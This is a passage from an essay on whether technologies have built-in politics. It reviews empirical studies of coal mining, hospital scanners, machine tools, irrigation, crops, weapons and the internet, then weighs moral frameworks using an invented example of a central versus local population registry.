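British coal miners traditionally worked in small, self-organizing groups that did the whole job of getting the coal. In the longwall method, which replaced this in many mines, dozens of men used cutting machines and conveyor belts to work one long face, with different tasks on different shifts. Eric Trist of the Tavistock Institute in London and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, studied the results. In *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951), they argued that mechanization had broken up the self-organizing groups, on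 which both safety and productivity had depended.

Some miners had found a way to combine longwall machinery with self-government, though the two could easily seem incompatible. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, a revised version of two chapters from a 1963 book, compared two working areas, called panels, in the same seam at neighboring pits. Both were ordinary working panels rather than experiments, and each had two 80-yard faces, one on each side of a tunnel. They used the same cutting equipment and similar haulage. On both panels, men undercut the coal with electrical machines, broke it up with explosives and shoveled it onto a conveyor, then moved the conveyor forward for the next day.

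On the conventional panel, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the composite panel, 41 men formed a single team and shared their pay equally. They rotated among tasks and shifts under a system they devised themselves, and men who finished one task early went straight on to the next.

| | Conventional panel | Composite panel |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks each man worked at (average) | 1.0 | 3.6 |
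| Absence, all reasons (percent of possible shifts) | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| Absence with no reason given | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Absence because of accidents | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Daily cycles running late at the end of the filling shift (percent) | 69 | 5 |
| Output per man per shift (tons) | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The conventional groups created extra work for one another. The men on the cutting machines were paid by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. The fillers were paid by the ton and gave little thought to whether their roof supports would get in the way of the men who moved the conveyor. About a third of all time at the face was spent on things other than the main tasks, mostly extra work that one group had caused another. Nobody objected much, because the extra work was paid. The composite panel, where everyone lost money if the team fell behind, had almost no such work.

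Trist and colleagues attribute the difference in absence mainly to the rotation. When the roof was bad, for instance, the same few men on the conventional panel had to cope with it day after day, and staying home was their only relief. The composite team could share the worst jobs. It went 65 weeks without losing a day's cut and never needed extra men. The conventional panel lost a day's cut after 12 weeks, even though it usually had extra men.

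The raw output figures exaggerate the composite team's advantage. Its coal was 26 inches thick, against 21 on the conventional panel, although it had more stone mixed in, and the conventional panel had more trouble with haulage. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each panel could have produced at full efficiency. The composite panel reached 95 percent of its potential and the conventional panel 67 percent, before any allowance for its poorer haulage. With that allowance, their estimate of 4.5 tons per man would put the conventional panel nearer 78 percent. But they considered the haulage trouble partly a result of the conventional system itself, because managers kept taking maintenance men away to help at faces that had fallen behind. So the real gap in efficiency was probably between 17 and 28 percentage points.

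The comparison covers only two panels, and the miners were not randomly assigned to them. Men who were willing to share their pay with 40 others may have been unusually cooperative to begin with. The methods of payment also differed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from self-government and how much from the shared pay. There is good reason to doubt that every mine would have gained as much by switching, but miners could run a mechanized longwall this way, since one team did it for more than a year.

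The composite team still had managers above it, and the schedule for hauling coal up the shaft still fixed which tasks belonged to which shift. Engels, who counted fixed hours as a form of authority, would have counted this schedule as one too. But the miners decided who did each task and what to do when the work fell behind, while on the conventional panel managers made those decisions.

The study also counts against the view that ownership decides the political result. The British government had nationalized the coal mines in 1947, so both panels had the same owner. Public ownership may have made the composite system easier to adopt, but the conventional system remained more common.

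According to Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working in the British Coal Mining Industry*, miners' self-government survived changes in how miners were paid and several new technologies, but not full automation with surveillance systems that let managers see what the men were doing. This could support the view that technology shapes authority, but managers chose to install those systems, and the miners' union had lost much of its power after the defeat of its 1984–85 strike, so the machinery was not the only thing that had changed.

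### The same scanner in two hospitals

In *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986), the American sociologist Stephen Barley compared two community hospitals in Massachusetts that started using the same type of CT scanner in 1982. A CT scanner combines X-rays from many angles into cross-sectional images of the body. Barley observed the two radiology departments for about a year, beginning before the scanners were in use. He recorded whether the radiologists, who are doctors, or the technologists, who operate the equipment, made the routine decisions during each scan.

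With ordinary X-rays, the technologists took the pictures and the radiologists interpreted them. The CT scanner upset this arrangement, because operators were much more useful if they could understand the images. At the hospital Barley called Suburban, experienced CT technologists worked with radiologists who mostly knew less about the scanner. The technologists soon made most of the routine decisions, and the radiologists, embarrassed to reveal their ignorance, began to avoid the scanner. At Urban, the radiologists had more experience than the technologists. They gave detailed orders, reversed the technologists' decisions and sometimes took over the controls.

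Technologists at both hospitals became more independent over time, but the radiologists at Urban kept a much larger share of the decisions than those at the other hospital. Barley concluded that the scanner gave people an occasion to change their relationships but did not determine the form they took.

Barley studied only two hospitals, so he could not separate the effect of experience from everything else that differed between them, such as the doctors' personalities. Still, the most likely explanation is the fairly small matter of who happened to know more when the machine arrived. Hospital managers could have changed that by hiring different people. If institutions decided the result here, they did so through staffing, not through ownership or finance.

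Technologists gained independence in both hospitals. The scanner may have led to this by making their knowledge more valuable. Or they may simply have needed less help as they learned, as they would have with any new machine. Barley's comparison can't show which explanation is right, because both hospitals had the scanner.

### Why managers chose numerical control

In *Forces of Production* (1984), a history of automatic machine tools, David Noble asked why American industry adopted numerical control instead of record-playback, which copied a machinist's movements.

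Engineers at General Electric and elsewhere had built working record-playback systems by the late 1940s. The US Air Force, however, paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop numerical control, and later paid for aircraft manufacturers to install it. Noble argues that managers liked numerical control because it moved planning from the shop floor, where machinists controlled it, to an office. He thinks they neglected record-playback largely because it left them dependent on machinists' skill.

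Managers also had technical reasons. Aircraft needed parts with complicated curves, and a machinist who couldn't cut such a part by hand couldn't record himself cutting it. This explains the Air Force's interest fairly well. It explains less well why companies also passed over record-playback for simple parts, and Noble's account is more plausible there.

Noble's history partly supports the view that institutions decide, because military money and managers' preferences determined which machines factories used. But it also supports Winner, because a manager who wanted more control would have had no reason to prefer one design if both had the same effect on who controlled the work.

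Numerically controlled machines still needed skilled operators, who had to notice faulty programs and stop the machine before it ruined an expensive part. Around 1970, managers at General Electric's factory in Lynn, Massachusetts, tried letting the operators of these machines run their own section without a foreman. This trial is closer to a test of the institutional view, because authority over the work changed while the equipment stayed the same. By Noble's account, the work improved, but managers ended the program after a few years because they were unwilling to give up control.

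Gert Hartmann and three colleagues found similar variety in 1983, when they compared British and West German companies that used computerized machine tools. German companies more often let machinists write or change the programs, while British companies tended to leave this to planning departments. The researchers connected the difference with training, since German companies had more workers, foremen and managers who had trained through apprenticeships in the trade. Managers had welcomed an earlier version of the machine as a way to take planning away from machinists, but German companies could use the later version to give some of it back.

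### What these comparisons can refute

One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a technology strictly requires a particular political relationship. The composite team shows that a mechanized longwall doesn't need management to coordinate separate groups of specialists. Suburban shows that a CT scanner doesn't need radiologists to direct each scan, and Urban shows that it doesn't need independent technologists.

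People who still believe in the requirement could count the pay system as part of the conventional longwall and say that the composite team used a different technology. But this would make their claim true by definition, like Mumford's claim about authoritarian technics.

The counterexamples are much weaker evidence against a claim about tendencies, because cases that attract researchers by being unusual are a poor guide to what normally happens. Suppose 90 of every 100 longwall faces had the conventional system. Even if one composite team succeeded, longwall machinery could still have a strong tendency to produce divided, closely managed work. Managers might instead have copied the division of labor from factories without much thought about what coal mining needed. Researchers would have to study many mines, including mines with other equipment, to tell these explanations apart.

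A result from one technology also cannot show that another technology could work without a particular political arrangement. The miners' success, for example, is no evidence that the crew of a missile submarine could decide by vote when to fire.

A study that compares two workplaces with the same machine can detect the effects of their different institutions, but not effects that the machine has in both places. For example, both of the departments Barley studied were in hospitals that had bought a scanner, so his study could not show whether scanners increase the power of hospitals over small clinics that can't afford them. Finding effects like that requires comparing places with the technology to places without it, or one place before and after the technology arrives.

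### Winner's reply to the constructivists

Winner (1993) makes a related complaint in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, accusing social constructivists of an "almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". He says they explain how a device came about and why it won out over the alternatives, but rarely ask how its adoption affected people's everyday lives, communities, sense of themselves or the distribution of power.

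The constructivists' best-known example is the bicycle. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described in 1984 how young athletic men saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s as exciting, while many women and older men saw it as dangerous. The low-wheeled "safety" bicycle eventually won over both groups. Winner could accept this account and still ask about the bicycle's effects, such as whether women who could ride to another town alone gained some independence from their families. He also asks who decides which social groups count as relevant. A history of a design may leave out people who had no influence over it, even though its consequences may be worst for them.

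Winner's other main objection is that constructivists avoid moral judgment. Sociologists of science had made a rule of not asking whether a theory was true when they explained why scientists believed it. Winner says that constructivists applied this rule to technology and became agnostic about whether a device did good or harm. He thought the timing was bad because many ordinary people had begun to ask how to rebuild a world centered on technology. Longo and Coeckelbergh quote his verdict that the black box the constructivists had opened was "still a remarkably hollow one". They read Winner's article as a warning not to discard older thinkers such as Marx, Mumford and Heidegger, who at least asked what technology was doing to human life.

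The complaint about consequences is fair to Woolgar, whose method makes it hard to state any consequence without putting it in doubt. It is much less fair to the workplace studies, which show that institutions matter while still paying attention to what happens to the people involved. Trist and colleagues counted accidents and absences, and Barley measured who made the decisions. Noble wrote about machine tools because he was angry about what managers had done with them.

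A sociologist who wants to know why technologists had more independence at Suburban has good reason to set aside the moral question of whether they should have had it, because strong views on that could distort the observations. But someone has to return to it afterward. A hospital manager who read Barley's study would know that either arrangement was possible, but would still have to find out which was safer for patients and decide how much the technologists' independence mattered.

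## Evidence that technologies have changed who holds power

Workplace studies like Barley's can't show whether a technology shifts power across a whole society. Comparing societies with and without the technology could show this, but the comparison is difficult because societies choose their technologies. If despots like building canals, countries with many canals will more often be ruled by despots, even if the canals do nothing to keep them in power.

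Economists and political scientists have looked for ways around this problem. Their studies involve four mechanisms that also come up in arguments about AI. A technology can create a bottleneck, such as the gate of a canal, that a few people control. It can make what people produce easier to tax. It can be so expensive that only a state can afford it, or so cheap that almost anyone can. And it can change whether rulers need the cooperation of many people.

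### Irrigation and control of a bottleneck

The German-American historian Karl Wittfogel argued in *Oriental Despotism* (1957) that large irrigation works needed strong central leadership, which grew into despotism in places such as Egypt, Mesopotamia and China. Most historians and anthropologists reject his theory, partly because states arose centuries before large-scale irrigation. But he could still be right that irrigation made states more autocratic, even if it didn't create them.

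In *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2017), Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender tested whether irrigation still affects how countries are governed. They think the key is control over water. Rain falls on everybody's fields, but canal water comes from one place, and whoever guards that place can cut off a farmer who causes trouble. Canals and dams were also expensive, so landlords or governments usually built and owned them. In a 2012 draft, they quote a geographer who saw this in Persia in the early twentieth century. A rich family would buy a stretch of desert, pay for a water system and attract hundreds of tenants, who then depended on the family for water.

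Bentzen and colleagues had three reasons for not relying on a direct comparison of how much land countries irrigate and how democratic they are. First, rich countries can afford more irrigation, and autocrats may be better at organizing large projects, so either could produce a misleading pattern. Second, nobody has reliable historical irrigation figures for each country. Third, even good figures for one year would miss the effect of irrigation accumulated over centuries.

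Bentzen and colleagues used the land's potential for irrigation instead, because no ruler can choose it. They define a country's irrigation potential as the share of its farmable land on which irrigation would more than double crop yields, as estimated by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The FAO made these estimates for small squares of land all over the world, based on soil, temperature, sunlight and rain. Irrigation potential is 1 for Egypt, 0.42 for Argentina, and 0 for Denmark and the United Kingdom.

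On a democracy scale from −10 to 10, countries whose agriculture depended on irrigation scored about six points lower than countries with rain-fed farming. That is slightly more than the difference in 2010 between Turkey (7) and Algeria (2). The unadjusted gap was nearly ten points, partly because Africa and Asia have both more irrigable land and more autocracies than other continents.

They found similar results among regions of the same country, where national laws and colonial history can't explain the difference. One such comparison used surveys of about 96,000 people in 70 countries. People in regions with high irrigation potential rated democracy lower, but only by about 0.07 points on a four-point scale. They also compared 770 farming societies that ethnographers had described, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Societies on land with high irrigation potential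 were more likely to have an elite that owed its position to control over land or other scarce resources. Only 40 of the 770 had such an elite, though, so this result depends on few cases.

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that they use geography as a proxy for technology. Among the societies with intensive farming, the correlation between irrigation potential and actual irrigation was only 0.31. Land with high potential is usually dry land near a river, which may favor autocrats for other reasons. In the Nile valley, the desert on both sides left farmers nowhere to go, which would have helped a ruler even if nobody controlled the water. Many dry countries also have oil or are mostly Muslim. In one version of the analysis, controlling for oil production reduced the gap by about a point, and controlling for the Muslim share of the population reduced it to under four points.

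An average gap of six points also doesn't mean that irrigation requires autocracy. Namibia has an irrigation potential of 0.56 and has held competitive elections since it became independent in 1990. Farmers can run canals themselves, too. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described how farmers around Valencia, in Spain, elect the officials who share out the river's water and judge disputes over it. Bentzen and colleagues reply that such arrangements tend to be unstable and short-lived compared with centralized ones, but Valencia's has lasted for centuries.

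The effect of irrigation seems to depend on a country's other institutions. In the draft, the gap was about 11 points among countries that Europeans never colonized and about six among former colonies, perhaps because colonial rule replaced some older ways of governing. Bentzen and colleagues think irrigation strengthened landed elites long ago, which later made those elites better able to resist democracy. So they don't think Sweden would turn into an autocracy overnight if its climate became like Egypt's.

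### Cereals and ease of taxing

Irrigation may also have helped rulers collect taxes. Egyptian officials could measure the height of the Nile's annual flood, estimate the harvest from it and set taxes accordingly, which made it hard for farmers to claim that the harvest had been poor.

In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) argue that states arose where crops were easy to tax. The usual explanation is that farming produced a surplus of food, which fed kings, soldiers and officials. They object that a larger harvest would normally have led to a larger population, with nothing left over. They think the kind of crop mattered more. Wheat and rice ripen at a known time, and people have to store the grain to eat during the rest of the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and where to look. The political scientist James Scott also linked states to the kind of crop,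 writing that "History records no cassava states". Cassava is a tropical root that can stay in the ground until somebody wants to eat it, and it soon rots once it is dug up. Roots and tubers are also about 70 percent water, which makes them a poor way to feed a distant army.

Mayshar and colleagues' first test uses the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies that grades each society's political hierarchy from 1 to 5. Simply comparing crops with hierarchy could mislead, because a ruler might have made people grow grain. So they estimated how many more calories cereals would yield than roots and tubers on each society's land. They used this to predict which crop the society would grow, then checked whether the predicted crop was related to hierarchy.

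In the simple comparison, societies that mainly grew cereals were about 0.7 levels higher than the rest. One level is roughly the step from a tribe to a small chiefdom. With the predicted crops, the difference was about 1.2 levels, or 0.9 after allowing for differences between continents. The productivity of the land made no detectable difference once cereals were taken into account.

The *Atlas* mostly describes fairly isolated societies, thousands of years after farming began. Mayshar and colleagues acknowledged this in a 2020 draft and added three other datasets. These cover the history of government in the territory of 159 present-day countries, the locations of ancient cities and monuments, and archaeological sites from before and after people took up farming.

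The most useful of these further tests uses the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Maize, potatoes and cassava reached new continents, so the best crops in many countries changed while their mountains and rivers stayed the same. This comes closer to testing a change in technology than any comparison based on fixed geography. Political hierarchies became more complex where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals over roots and tubers.

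In a replication with the same main title, Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023), in *The Origin of the State*, rechecked the analysis of the *Atlas*. They got almost exactly the published results from the original data and code, but several reasonable changes weakened them:

- When they limited the influence of the most extreme 3 percent of values for the advantage of cereals, the main estimate fell by half, and chance could plausibly explain what remained.
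- When they left out societies that didn't farm, the effect of cereals was no longer statistically significant in some versions of the test. Societies that relied more on farming had more complex hierarchies, whichever crop they grew.
- In one version that allowed for climate, the productivity of the land predicted hierarchy and cereals did not.

Cook and colleagues conclude that their checks add nuance to the main results and "sometimes eroded support" for them. The weaker support doesn't show that cereals had no effect, because some of the changes also made the estimates less precise. The simple association between cereals and hierarchy holds up well, but it is less certain that cereals caused the hierarchy or that land productivity had nothing to do with it. The replication didn't cover the other three datasets, including the one used for the test based on the exchange of crops.

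If Mayshar and colleagues are right, a crop's political effects depend on whether people can store it, and technology can change that. Farmers in the high Andes preserved potatoes by letting them freeze at night and dry in the sun. The result, called chuño, keeps for years, and the Inca state filled its storehouses with it. So the Inca empire doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, even though many of its subjects lived largely on potatoes.

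### Weapons and the cost of access

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, a newspaper column from October 1945, the English writer George Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers inherently tyrannical, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic. He added that a simple weapon strengthens the weak as long as nobody can counter it.

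Orwell thought the musket had made the American and French revolutions possible, and that cheap, easily smuggled rifles had let Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans fight for their independence. He wrote that an atom bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have caused a return to barbarism, but might also have ended the centralized police state. Because the bomb was enormously expensive, he expected two or three superstates to divide the world and rule it without fear of revolt.

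He had no doubt there were exceptions, and they are easy to find. The English longbow was cheap, but England had powerful kings throughout the period its armies relied on it, and the peasants who rebelled in 1381 lost. In sixteenth-century Japan, warlords gave muskets to large numbers of ordinary foot soldiers. This helped Toyotomi Hideyoshi unify the country, and in 1588 he ordered farmers to hand over their weapons. Expensive weapons haven't always protected despots either. The Shah of Iran had one of the best-equipped armies in the world when he lost power in 1979, and many of today's democracies began in the age of tanks and bombers.

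Orwell's condition that nobody can counter the weapon also matters. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, opponents of the army fought it with 3D-printed guns and with small commercial drones that they adapted to drop bombs. The army later acquired many drones of its own and equipment to jam its opponents' drones.

In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) recorded when countries adopted each of 29 military technologies and compared all independent countries between 1820 and 2010. Weapons spread from Western Europe and the United States much faster than economic development did. Many governments therefore had modern artillery or aircraft before their countries had much industry or a large middle class.

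Hariri and Wingender found in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that, among autocracies with similar incomes, those with more advanced weapons than the median were half as likely to become democracies. Resistance to the government made democracy more likely, but only where weapons weren't ahead of the economy. Governments that fear a revolt may buy more weapons, which could distort the comparison, so Hariri and Wingender predicted each country's weapons from those other countries had adopted, giving more weight to nearby countries.

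Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, found that the main results largely held up when they gave more weight to recently adopted weapons or left out one country, decade or region at a time. They were less sure about the method of prediction. One check suggested that weapons in other countries were also related to a country's income, trade and wars, which could affect democracy independently of its weapons, though a shortage of computing power limited this check.

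These findings support Orwell's conclusion better than his reason for it. A tank costs far more than a musket, but Hariri and Wingender point out that modern weapons cause more destruction per dollar and per soldier than older ones. They help autocrats because they let a small loyal force defeat a large crowd, so the number of people needed to use a weapon may matter more than its price.

### Mass armies and the need for cooperation

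Each Athenian warship needed about 170 rowers, many of them poor citizens. An Athenian critic of democracy in the fifth century BC conceded that it was fair for the poor to have more power than the rich, because the poor rowed the ships that made the city strong. The ships were expensive, so this case does not fit Orwell's rule that expensive weapons favor despots.

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski made a similar argument about modern armies. According to Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*, he argued that cheap rifles made mass conscription possible, which encouraged governments to extend political rights. Tanks and aircraft later weakened this pressure by making mass armies obsolete. The economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni modeled a related bargain, described in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and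 wars* (2017). In their model, once rulers need the population to fight, they take less for themselves, provide more public services and try to make people feel part of one nation.

The argument holds only if technology makes rulers need large armies and this need gives the soldiers political power. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) tested whether technology affected the size of armies, using data on 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000.

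Before railroads, a very large army had to live largely off the land it marched through, because wagons couldn't carry enough food for its men and horses. Napoleon's troops moved quickly partly because they would have starved staying in one place. Railroads made it possible to supply millions of soldiers, and the telegraph made it possible to command them. From about 1970, precise long-range weapons such as cruise missiles made such large armies less useful.

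In a 2013 version of the study, Onorato and colleagues found that great powers at war had about two million more soldiers on average after 1859, when France first made significant use of railroads in a war. The share of the population under arms rose by about two percentage points, from an average of 1.6 percent in the eighteenth century. It fell back to roughly its old level after 1970. They found no comparable jump after the French Revolution, although many historians have credited the Revolution's idea of the "nation in arms" with creating mass armies.

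Other things changed around 1859 and 1970, and the two world wars account for much of the increase. But Onorato and colleagues also found that countries with more miles of railroad mobilized more of their people. Governments that expected a war often took control of existing lines, but with a few exceptions they didn't build more track, which is evidence against the idea that they built railroads because they wanted large armies. The evidence about missiles is weaker, since great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

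The study measures the size of armies and not the rights that soldiers gained, so it is much weaker evidence about whether large armies give soldiers political power. A ruler who needs many soldiers can bargain with them or threaten them. Some governments extended rights in wartime, as Britain did in 1918, near the end of the First World War, when it gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to many women over 30. But Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 and had no elected parliament until after the revolution of 1905, and the Soviet Union later raised one of the largest armies in history without allowing free elections.

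Rulers can also offer soldiers something other than votes. Onorato and colleagues mention China in the 1940s, where the Communists took land from landlords while recruiting peasants to fight. This ended the privileges of one class and gave many soldiers a reason to fight, but it didn't let them vote the Communists out.

### The internet

Many people expected the internet to spread democracy because it made publishing cheap. Someone with a computer no longer needed a printing press or a broadcasting license to reach a large audience. In 2000 President Bill Clinton joked that China's efforts to control the internet were like "trying to nail Jell-O to the wall".

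The political scientist Taylor Boas thought the internet had no inherent politics and that its effects depended on who built and governed it. In *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (2003), he and Shanthi Kalathil studied eight countries, including China, Cuba, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, and concluded that the internet didn't necessarily threaten authoritarian governments. Saudi Arabia, for example, kept the public offline until 1999, when it was ready to filter all foreign traffic. It did this by sending the traffic through a state-run center, although the internet was supposed to have no center.

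In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, the economists Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) combined maps of mobile internet coverage with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, people's approval of their government fell as fast mobile internet reached their region. Approval fell only where the government didn't censor the internet, and it fell more where the government censored newspapers and television. News of corruption also affected people's opinions more in regions with mobile internet.

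The same phones had different effects under different censorship rules, which supports Boas. But in Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya's data, uncensored mobile internet lowered approval of whoever was in power, on average. If the internet had no political tendency at all, it should have raised approval about as often as it lowered it in countries that didn't censor it.

A technology can weaken a government without making the country more democratic. A study of European elections found that the spread of mobile internet shifted votes from governing parties to populist parties, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Some of those populists wanted to limit the power of courts and journalists once in office.

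Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020) found clearer evidence about protest in Russia, where people demonstrated after the disputed 2011 parliamentary election. The social network VK had started among students at one university in St. Petersburg, so it spread early to the towns those students happened to come from. This let the researchers separate VK's effect from that of a town's politics. A 10 percent increase in the number of VK users made a protest 4.6 percent more likely and raised the number of protesters by 19 percent. VK also increased support for the government, so it probably contributed to protest more by helping people organize than by turning them against their rulers.

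VK's founder left in 2014, saying that allies of President Vladimir Putin had gained control of the company, and in 2021 firms with ties to the state energy company Gazprom took over VK. Russians could still use VK to find one another, but its new owners had little reason to protect people organizing protests.

Access to censored information may not have much effect by itself. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave about 1,000 university students in Beijing free software to bypass Chinese censorship. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time reading blocked foreign news. When Chen and Yang also encouraged students to visit blocked news sites for a few months, many kept reading them afterward and became more critical of the government. Censorship in China therefore depended partly on people not seeking out blocked information.

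Governments can also use the internet to find their opponents. Anita Gohdes (2020) studied killings by the Syrian government during the civil war and found that a larger share targeted particular people where the internet worked well, while more were indiscriminate where the government had restricted access. She argues that the government learned about its opponents from their online activity and lost that information when it cut them off.

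In 2023 Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed almost 500 studies of digital media and politics. They found that digital media were often associated with greater political participation and knowledge, especially in autocracies and new democracies. Digital media were also associated with lower trust, more polarization and more support for populists, especially in established democracies. Many of these studies report only correlations, but the differences between countries are another reason to doubt that the internet has the same political effect everywhere.

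Government shutdowns of the internet and social media have had very different results. Uganda's government cut off the internet on the eve of the January 2021 election, and President Yoweri Museveni, who had ruled since 1986, stayed in power with the support of the army. In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms. Young people who were already angry about corruption protested, the police killed at least 19 of them, and the prime minister resigned within a week of the ban.

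## Whether what a technology encourages makes it better or worse

People who agree about how a technology affects who has power still have to decide whether that effect makes the technology better or worse. For example, a country could keep records of its residents' addresses, incomes, religions and medical needs in one national database, or let each town keep its own. The national database favors central power because one official can find anyone in the country with a single search. A government could use that search to keep paying a widow's pension after she moves, but a dictator could also use it to find every member of a minority he wanted to get rid of.

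There are at least five views on what follows morally from a tendency like this. Some are about what the designers built and others are about what the country should choose, so a person can hold more than one. But they sometimes lead to opposite judgments of the same registry.

### What its designers meant it to achieve

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes (2014), in *Can Technology Embody Values?*, judge an artifact by the values its designers built into it. People value some things for their own sake and others only as a means. A thing's value can also depend partly on its relation to something else. A woman may value a wedding ring for its own sake, for example, but only because it belonged to her mother. Van de Poel and Kroes think artifacts can have this sort of value. They doubt that mere usefulness is a value at all, since nobody has a reason to use a sharp knife unless they already have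 a reason to cut something.

On their account, an artifact embodies a value if it can help bring that value about in suitable circumstances, and can do so because somebody designed it for that purpose. A sea dike embodies safety because it can protect people from floods and engineers designed it to do so. A bread knife may help keep a family healthy, but it doesn't embody health, because cutlers don't design knives for that purpose. A pacemaker designed to save lives wouldn't embody that value either if the design were so bad that it was likely to kill patients.

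Van de Poel and Kroes also separate the value an artifact embodies from the value people realize by using it. A speed bump embodies traffic safety, even if somebody puts one on a racetrack to make the race harder. Similarly, a registry designed to get medicine to sick people would embody care for the sick, even if a dictator later used it to hunt people down.

This is a sensible way to judge designers' work, and it explains why people can object to an instrument of torture that nobody has used yet. It is less helpful for questions about power. The inventors of the tomato harvester didn't mean to drive small growers out of business, so the harvester doesn't meet the conditions for embodying that result. Van de Poel and Kroes claim only that their conditions are sufficient, so they leave open whether an artifact could embody a value without meeting them. But designers probably didn't intend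 many of the political effects that historians and economists have found, such as the effect of railroads on the size of armies, and the account can't be used to judge those cases.

In 2021, the philosopher Michael Klenk raised a further problem for the view that designers' intentions help settle which values an artifact embodies. If a second company copies a machine part for part for its own reasons, then on this view the two machines may embody different values, even though nobody can tell them apart. To judge either machine, a critic would have to find out what whoever designed or copied it intended, and the records may be lost.

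### What it lets people do

Klenk proposes looking instead at affordances, the abilities an artifact gives certain people in certain conditions. On his account, an artifact embodies a value if there is moral reason to welcome or oppose such an ability. An AK-47 lets almost anyone who wants to kill do so easily, and there is reason to oppose giving people that ability, so the rifle is bad. It is bad whatever its designer wanted, and even if nobody ever fires it. Klenk compares an affordance to a person's disposition, such as a readiness to tell the truth, which we can admire even if it has never been tested.

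This account suits questions about power better than the first, because power is largely a matter of what people can do. To judge the central registry, we would ask who can search it, what they can find out and what they can do to the people they find. We wouldn't need to know what its designers intended. The answer can also change over time, as it should, because a government can track people much more easily once clerks have typed its paper records into a computer.

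The difficulty is that nearly every object makes nearly everything possible to some degree. Klenk mentions a comic film in which a murderer spends years killing a man with a spoon. To avoid concluding that spoons are as bad as rifles, Klenk suggests asking how many people would gain an ability from the artifact, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are.

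These questions work for spoons, but they don't settle the case of the registry. People would disagree about whether a dictatorship counts as normal circumstances. Someone whose country has had the same constitution for two centuries might dismiss the possibility, while someone who has lived through three coups would not. The central registry also lets officials both pay pensions promptly and round people up. Marking each ability as good or bad doesn't settle which should count for more. That depends on how likely people are to use each ability and how much good or harm would follow.

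### Its expected results

The most direct way to use that information is to judge a technology by its expected results. Moral theories that focus on results, called consequentialist, hold that people should do as much good as they can, or at least that their reasons to act come from good results. The philosopher Philip Brey (2018) applies a similar idea to technology by asking whether its effects help or hinder a society in achieving the values that make it good.

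We can compare the two registries using invented figures. Suppose the central registry would bring benefits worth 100 over its lifetime, and the local one 90, because towns would duplicate work and lose track of people who move. If an abusive government seized the records, the central registry would cause harm worth 200 and the local one 60. If the chance of a seizure is *p*, we multiply the harm by *p* and subtract the result from the benefit, which gives an expected value of 100 − 200*p* for the central registry and 90 − 60*p* for the local one.

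| Chance of seizure (invented) | Central registry | Local registry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 90 | 87 |
| About 7 percent | 86 | 86 |
| 10 percent | 80 | 84 |

The central registry's extra benefit is 10, and its extra expected harm is 140 times the chance of seizure. These are equal when the chance is 1 in 14, or just over 7 percent, so the central registry is better at 5 percent and the local one is better at 10 percent. Two countries that agree on every other figure could therefore be right to choose different registries if their chances of seizure differ.

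The result also depends on the time period considered. A registry could easily last forty years, but people may think of 5 percent as the chance that an abusive government will take over in the next ten. If the chance is 5 percent in each decade, the chance of at least one takeover in forty years is about 19 percent, and the local registry comes out ahead by about 79 to 63.

A second mistake would be to ignore the registry's effect on the chance of a seizure. Control of the government is worth more to a would-be dictator if it comes with a list of everyone's address and religion. Suppose the central registry raised the chance of a seizure from 5 percent to 8 percent. That registry would then be worth 84, and the local one 87. The central registry's tendency to concentrate power would count against it both by making a seizure more harmful and by making it more likely.

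The invented figures also depend on local records being much safer, which isn't always true. When Germany invaded the Netherlands in 1940, Dutch towns kept their own population registers, which recorded religion. The registers had a standard form and were overseen by a national inspectorate, and the occupiers could give orders to every town at once. In 1941 they made Jews register with the local authorities, who passed the information on. About three-quarters of the country's Jews died in the Holocaust, a much higher share than in Belgium or France. Historians give several reasons for the difference, including the quality of the registers. A local registry offers protection only if some towns can refuse, or if the records don't contain the information persecutors want.

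The main advantage of judging a technology by its results is that this covers unintended effects and makes people compare the technology with the alternatives. Nobody knows the real figures, which is a fair objection. But people still have to choose a registry, and if they refuse to estimate the chance that it will be seized, they will be relying on a guess that nobody can check.

A total can also hide who gets hurt, which is more worrying. The benefit of 100 might consist of small conveniences for millions of people, while the harm of 200 falls entirely on one minority. Miller makes a related point about slavery. He says that it creates economic growth and lowers prices, but that we don't weigh these gains against the harm to the slaves when we judge it. Someone who judges by results can reply that the harm is so great that no honest calculation would favor slavery. But many people think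 that slavery would be wrong even if the calculation did favor it, and that anyone who does the calculation misunderstands why slavery is wrong.

### Power that nobody uses

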